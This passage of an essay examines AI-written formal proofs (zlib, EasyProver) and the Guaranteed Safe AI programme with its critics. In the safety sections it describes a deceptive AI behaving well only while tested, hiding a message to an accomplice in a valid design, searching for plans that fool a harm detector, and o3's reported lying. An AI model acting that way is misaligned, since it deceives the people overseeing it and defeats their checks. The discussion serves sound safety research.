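In the harder test, one AI agent wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about what each program should do. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 52.7% of them. It proved 66.7% of those for easy puzzles and 37.6% of those for hard ones. Proofs about real code are longer because they have to show that numbers never overflow their fixed width and that list indexes never point past the end. Some of the unproved statements may also be false. The programs are still simpler than typical commercial code, since Ganguly and colleagues left out hash tables, programs that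 keep a changing internal state, and other features that their tools do not support.

### What the proofs of real systems cover

The best-documented case of AI verifying widely used software is zlib, a compression library. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite it in Lean with minimal guidance. The main theorem is that decompressing data compressed at any level returns the original. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, the work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof.

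The theorem applies only to data smaller than one gibibyte, a limit that the plain-language requirement does not include. De Moura attributes the limit to how Claude built the proof and expects that a human engineer would remove it.

A more serious gap, like the one in the sorting example, is that the theorem alone does not establish that the output is smaller or that other programs can read it. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the round-trip equation, although they compress nothing. The evidence that the Lean version agrees with the original C library is that it passed the library's existing tests. The proof also covers only the Lean source code, so users still have to trust the compiler that turns it into a running program. In February 2026, a faster version and a proof that it matches the first were still in progress.

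Math Inc's own example is FRI, a protocol that cryptographers use to check, with little computation, that a large set of data has a required algebraic form. Electric Sheep's *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*, an essay by one of the company's investors written with two of its staff, says that anyone can now mechanically verify the protocol's correctness. The essay gives neither the theorem nor the assumptions behind it, so it is poor evidence of what Math Inc proved. A proof about a protocol also doesn't show that a particular program implements it correctly.

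Tegmark said in November 2025 that his group was working to formally verify Signal, which he expected to become the first formally verified messaging app.

People had verified important software long before AI could help. According to Brun and colleagues, Airbus uses the verified C compiler CompCert for aircraft control systems, and Firefox, Chrome and Android include code from the verified cryptographic library HACL*. AWS says in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026) that it has proved the correctness of its authorization engine, cryptographic code and virtualization layer. Verification took a lot of work, which AI is now reducing. CompCert needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler, and Amazon has verified only critical parts of the design of its storage service S3.

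### Who writes the specification

Making proofs easier to produce does not help a team that can't say what its software should do. Brun and colleagues observe that users and developers often do not know precisely what they want, and don't state what seems obvious to them. A complete specification can take more code than the system it describes and be almost as hard to validate. Math Inc's investor agrees that specification is "the real bottleneck".

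The system Szegedy proposed in 2019 would automate this step too, by writing the specification from a description in ordinary language. That saves labour, but somebody must still judge whether the translation is faithful. Translation also cannot settle details missing from the description, such as what to do with two customers of the same age.

De Moura expects people to keep that job. AI will draft specifications, he says in his lecture slides, but a person has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is what they meant. He regards writing specifications as the core of future engineering. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then having an AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same answer. For sorting, the slow program could repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining number, which takes only a few lines of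 code that a reader can check.

He also argues that attempting a proof exposes hidden assumptions, because the proof gets stuck wherever one is missing. This works for assumptions that the proof needs, but it would not have exposed the empty-list sort, where the proof went through at once. His suggestion that AI could explain specifications in plain language to people who can't read them would require those people to trust an AI again.

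These replies work best for cryptography, where the function to compute usually has a short mathematical definition that experts have already agreed on. Ruling out timing leaks requires a separate specification and a model of the hardware, but cryptographers know to ask for both. The replies work nearly as well for compilers, where the compiled program must behave as the source program does. Once somebody has formally defined both languages, every later compiler can reuse the definitions.

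The method also suits chips, because a designer can compare a circuit with the documented behaviour of each instruction. Engineers have used automatic solvers to make this comparison for decades. Szegedy pointed out in 2019 that some parts, such as the unit that does decimal arithmetic, may need higher-level reasoning than those solvers provide, which AI provers could supply. De Moura predicts that verified designs will take weeks instead of a year, but he names no chip produced this way.

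Ordinary applications are much harder to verify. No document defines the correct behaviour of a hiring tool or a photo app, and the owners often change their minds about what they want. But some requirements apply to nearly all software, such as not crashing, hanging or corrupting memory. An AI could prove that a program meets these requirements without anyone agreeing on what the program is for, and that alone would remove many security holes.

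Szegedy complains about apps that break under refactoring, a problem that is also easier to solve than the general one. Refactoring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so the old version can serve as the specification for the new one, and an AI could try to prove the two equivalent. A new version proved equivalent would keep the old one's bugs. A new feature has no old version to serve as its specification, so somebody has to decide what it should do.

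## Would verified reasoning make AI systems safe?

Suppose an AI system controls the valve that lets water into a tank. Its answer is correct if the flow rate it calculates follows from the figures engineers gave it. Its action is safe if the real tank doesn't overflow. Its aims are good if it wouldn't flood the building even when it could do it unnoticed. People treat these as one claim when they call an AI trustworthy, but a correct calculation can start from a wrong figure, and a system with bad aims can behave safely while someone restrains it.

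Szegedy has always claimed that formal verification can establish correct answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper he co-wrote, extends the claim to safe actions by proposing to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification. His position on good aims is less clear. The Flip Side asked him whether formal AI can help prevent deceptive AI, and The Information Bottleneck asked whether anyone can formally verify alignment, but the published notes list only the questions. His argument is strongest where it doesn't depend on the answers, because he wants verification to make an AI's aims matter less.

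### Accepting proofs from a system nobody trusts

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make this version of the argument most directly in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They would require a safety proof for every action an AI recommends, even if nobody understands how the AI works. People can check such proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the system that wrote them. Even a deceptive system cannot get the kernel to accept a false claim unless it finds a bug in the kernel.

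Testing offers no such protection, because a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Tests also miss many problems that don't involve deception. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

A dishonest system could cause trouble without proving anything false. It could refuse to answer or pick whichever correct answer suits its purposes. For example, an AI designing a protective mask could hide a message to an accomplice in the surface pattern, and the mask would still meet every requirement.

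Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, answers this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She would require a second proof that the solution is the only one possible. The AI can then either give that solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, used the mask as his example in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. After cost, weight and efficiency, the specification would add enough tiebreakers, perhaps 50, to leave only one design. One tiebreaker might be the smoothest shape. This would stop the hidden message, but it would also exclude every task for which nobody can specify what makes one answer the best.

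The 2024 paper also suggests training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and have less scope to seek power. Developers have since used general-purpose models instead. Claude, which wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is one, so anyone who doubts its aims has to rely on the checker and on whatever confines the model while it works.

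### Nobody can define a cat

The Flip Side also lists a segment on the limits of formalizing concepts like "cat detection". Proving that an image classifier is right would require a formal statement of which arrangements of pixels show a cat, and nobody has one. Developers train networks on labelled photographs because they can't write the rule down.

In 2013, Szegedy and his colleagues reported adversarial examples, which showed how far the rule a network learns can be from the one people use. The researchers started with an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a different label. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the altered images, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained network.

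Part of the problem does have a formal statement. If f is the network, x is a photograph and ε is the largest change to be tolerated, the requirement is that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x).

The requirement is that every image x′ close enough to the photograph x gets the same label as x. A proof of this would rule out adversarial examples around that photograph. But a classifier that labels everything "cat" also meets the requirement, much as the function that returned an empty list met the specification for sorting.

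Size is another obstacle. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Tegmark would therefore have the network write verified code, and deploy that code instead of the network. For a cat detector, this might produce readable code, but there would still be no definition of a cat to prove it against. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

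Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole system rather than for each of its parts. A self-driving car doesn't have to know that the animal ahead is a cat if it stops for any obstacle. This makes the problem smaller, but the car still has to detect the obstacle, and it uses neural networks for that too.

### How a proof could cover an action

Guaranteed safe AI, the research programme that the 2024 paper defines, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails. Together they guarantee that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the AI will not cause harm as the specification defines it, or that the probability of such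 harm will not exceed the proven limit.

Szegedy's work belongs to the verifier. The paper presents his plan for a system that learns to translate and prove the existing mathematical literature as one way to get an AI that can write such proofs. It contributes much less to the other two components, as the water tank shows. Suppose the drain removes 2 litres a minute and the inflow never exceeds 2:

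```
theorem never_rises (level inflow : Nat) (cap : inflow ≤ 2) :
    level + inflow - 2 ≤ level := by omega
```

Here `level` is the number of litres in the tank at the start of a minute, and `omega` is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. The theorem is that the level a minute later is no higher. Lean's subtraction stops at zero, which is correct here because a tank can't hold a negative amount. Applying the theorem minute after minute shows that the tank never overflows. The world model is the expression `level + inflow - 2`, and the specification is that the level must not rise.

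Now suppose leaves clog the drain and it removes only 1 litre a minute. With 2 litres a minute flowing in, the tank gains 1 litre a minute, so a tank with 60 litres of room starts to overflow after an hour. The proof is still valid, but the 2 in the formula no longer matches the drain, and the kernel cannot detect the mismatch.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such doubts. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, then a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand per minute, we can be at least 94% confident in the tank's guarantee over an hour, but the bound falls to 24% over a day. The value of ε has to come from experience with real drains.

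### Can a model capture the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) turns the clogged drain example into a general objection. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has an exact symbolic description of the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The tool could not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

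Biology is harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson thinks proving this would require simulating a virus in an entire human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

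Ammann replies that a safety proof needs only a sound over-approximation, a model that includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not, rather than an exact prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which means modelling a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. The machine would not make anything that might get in. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system she wants to build on it is beyond current capabilities. The check would also miss other kinds of harm, such as Dickson's example of a sequence that somebody inserts directly into a cell's DNA.

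An over-approximation of the tank could assume that the drain removes anywhere from 1 to 2 litres a minute. The proof then works only if the inflow is capped at 1 litre a minute, so the clogged drain does no harm but the tank handles half as much water. If the drain might block completely, the only inflow that can be proved safe is zero. Allowing for more failures in this way can make a system useless well before the model covers enough of them to make it safe.

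Ammann also describes a design that greatly reduces this problem. An advanced controller runs the system as long as a simple backup could still return it to safety. For the tank, the backup could check a gauge every minute and shut the inlet once there is room for less than 4 litres, or two minutes of inflow. The tank can run at full flow until then, and it cannot overflow even if the drain is completely blocked. The proof now depends on the gauge and the valve, which engineers can test and duplicate, rather than on the drain.

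This seems a better answer to Dickson than a more detailed model, but it works because shutting the inlet is always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a moving car's controller without a backup that can stop the car. There may be no such backup for a virus that has already left the laboratory.

In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader approves of such monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This overlooks that the monitor checks the assumptions on which the guarantee depends. The same reader calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and supporters of the approach have less evidence against this objection. Dickson writes that no engineered system has a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour of the kind they want.

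Some of the dispute is about how much the supporters promise. Dickson thinks they promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper allows the specification itself to include probabilities of harm. Dickson would find rough estimates much more reasonable but also much less interesting, since an estimate that a machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time would reassure nobody.

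He also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. Ammann would attach the proof to the machine cryptographically, so the buyer would have to trust tamper-resistant hardware instead. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about the whole approach, saying that a world model just moves the problem because somebody then has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and this one requires people to write them down. In the tank example that is an advantage, because an inspector who reads the proof knows to check the drain.

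### Advice and judgement

An overflowing tank is easy to define, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider a much harder requirement, that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice to leave a job harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

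The paper allows specifications in which a trained neural network stands in for a concept that nobody can define. This brings back the cat problem in a worse form. Szegedy and his colleagues had to search for images that fooled a classifier, and an AI that searches for plans a harm detector will accept is doing much the same thing. It may find harmful plans that the detector misses.

Some of the paper's own examples show how much work remains in writing formal specifications. For an AI that translates code, the specification is that the old and new programs are equivalent, which has a formal meaning. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, the specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment. That describes a good doctor, but it is too informal to give to a proof assistant.

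Ammann accepts that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. An Alignment Forum reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how much valuable work would be left if people used AI only where they could prove its answers sound and unique. Dalrymple has since estimated it at 5 to 12% of GDP.

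Dalrymple gave no calculation, so the figure is little more than an informed guess, but it is low even though he had every reason to want a high one. It is hard to reconcile with Szegedy's hope for a checkable layer underneath all reasoning. Verification could still be useful for more tasks than the figure covers, because Dalrymple was counting only those with a single provable answer. A doctor's AI could prove that it had calculated a dose correctly from the patient's weight, even if the decision to prescribe the drug was still a matter of judgement.

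### Correct results in the wrong hands

A proof that a program has a security hole is as useful to an attacker as to the program's owner. A safety specification could forbid harmful uses, but someone who intends harm can write a different specification or do without one.

Confining AI to narrow tools doesn't solve this either. Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone with access to a tool can ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and repeat the question in a loop. This turns the tool into an agent, and proofs about the tool alone don't cover what the robot does.

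Szegedy "distrusts humanity more than he distrusts AI", according to the description of his interview with The Information Bottleneck. If that greater distrust is justified, verification addresses the smaller of the two dangers. It makes an AI follow its specification more reliably, which does not protect against a person who specifies something harmful. The description does not include how he reconciles this distrust with his case for verification.

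His allies' best reply is that verification also helps potential victims. Ammann argues that an AI that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas software with a proof of security could free defenders from having to find bugs before attackers do. This argument is persuasive for the kinds of attack that the specification covers. She also mentions checks on DNA orders and on how much computing power a data centre has used, which people could carry out without trusting each other.

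Dalrymple and colleagues add that outsiders can read and debate a written specification, and they want the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. But a specification restrains only people who agree to follow it.

### What became of the programme

Dalrymple's original plan depended on such an agreement. Until 2026 he ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Ammann now leads. In the Cognitive Revolution interview he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they keep it in a containment vessel. The AI would work inside a sealed system, and people would take out only software or small single-purpose neural networks that came with proofs. He expected governments to require everyone with enough computing power to use this method or an equivalent.

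He still thinks the method is technically feasible, but he no longer expects governments to agree on it. He blames China's effort to make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, which he thinks gives Chinese leaders good reason to reject a slowdown. He also says the method would have to be ready now to prevent dangerous superintelligence, and it is not.

The programme has so far funded mostly theory. In July 2026 Dalrymple said a thesis of several hundred pages, setting out the mathematics for large world models, was due in September. He expected usable tools by the end of 2027 for areas including power grids, supply chains and drug manufacturing. Programmers have also begun work on Kolm, a database that checks very large proofs while many AI agents are still building them, and they plan to connect it to Lean.

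Dalrymple now has a different purpose for the tools. He expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to have good aims, and he wants the good ones to use proofs to rely on each other's work and defend against the rest. Proofs were supposed to make people safe whatever an AI's aims were, but this plan works only if many systems already have good aims. His evidence that they will comes largely from his own conversations with models, and he admits that he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else.

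Dalrymple has also turned against a kind of training that Szegedy recommends. According to the episode's notes, he wants AI companies to stop using reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker decides what earns a reward, and he blames it for persistent lying by OpenAI's o3 model. Szegedy wants the kernel to be such a checker. Dalrymple's diagnosis may not apply to the kernel, because it is so hard to fool. But rewarding a model for valid proofs doesn't directly train it to be honest in conversations where there is nothing to check.
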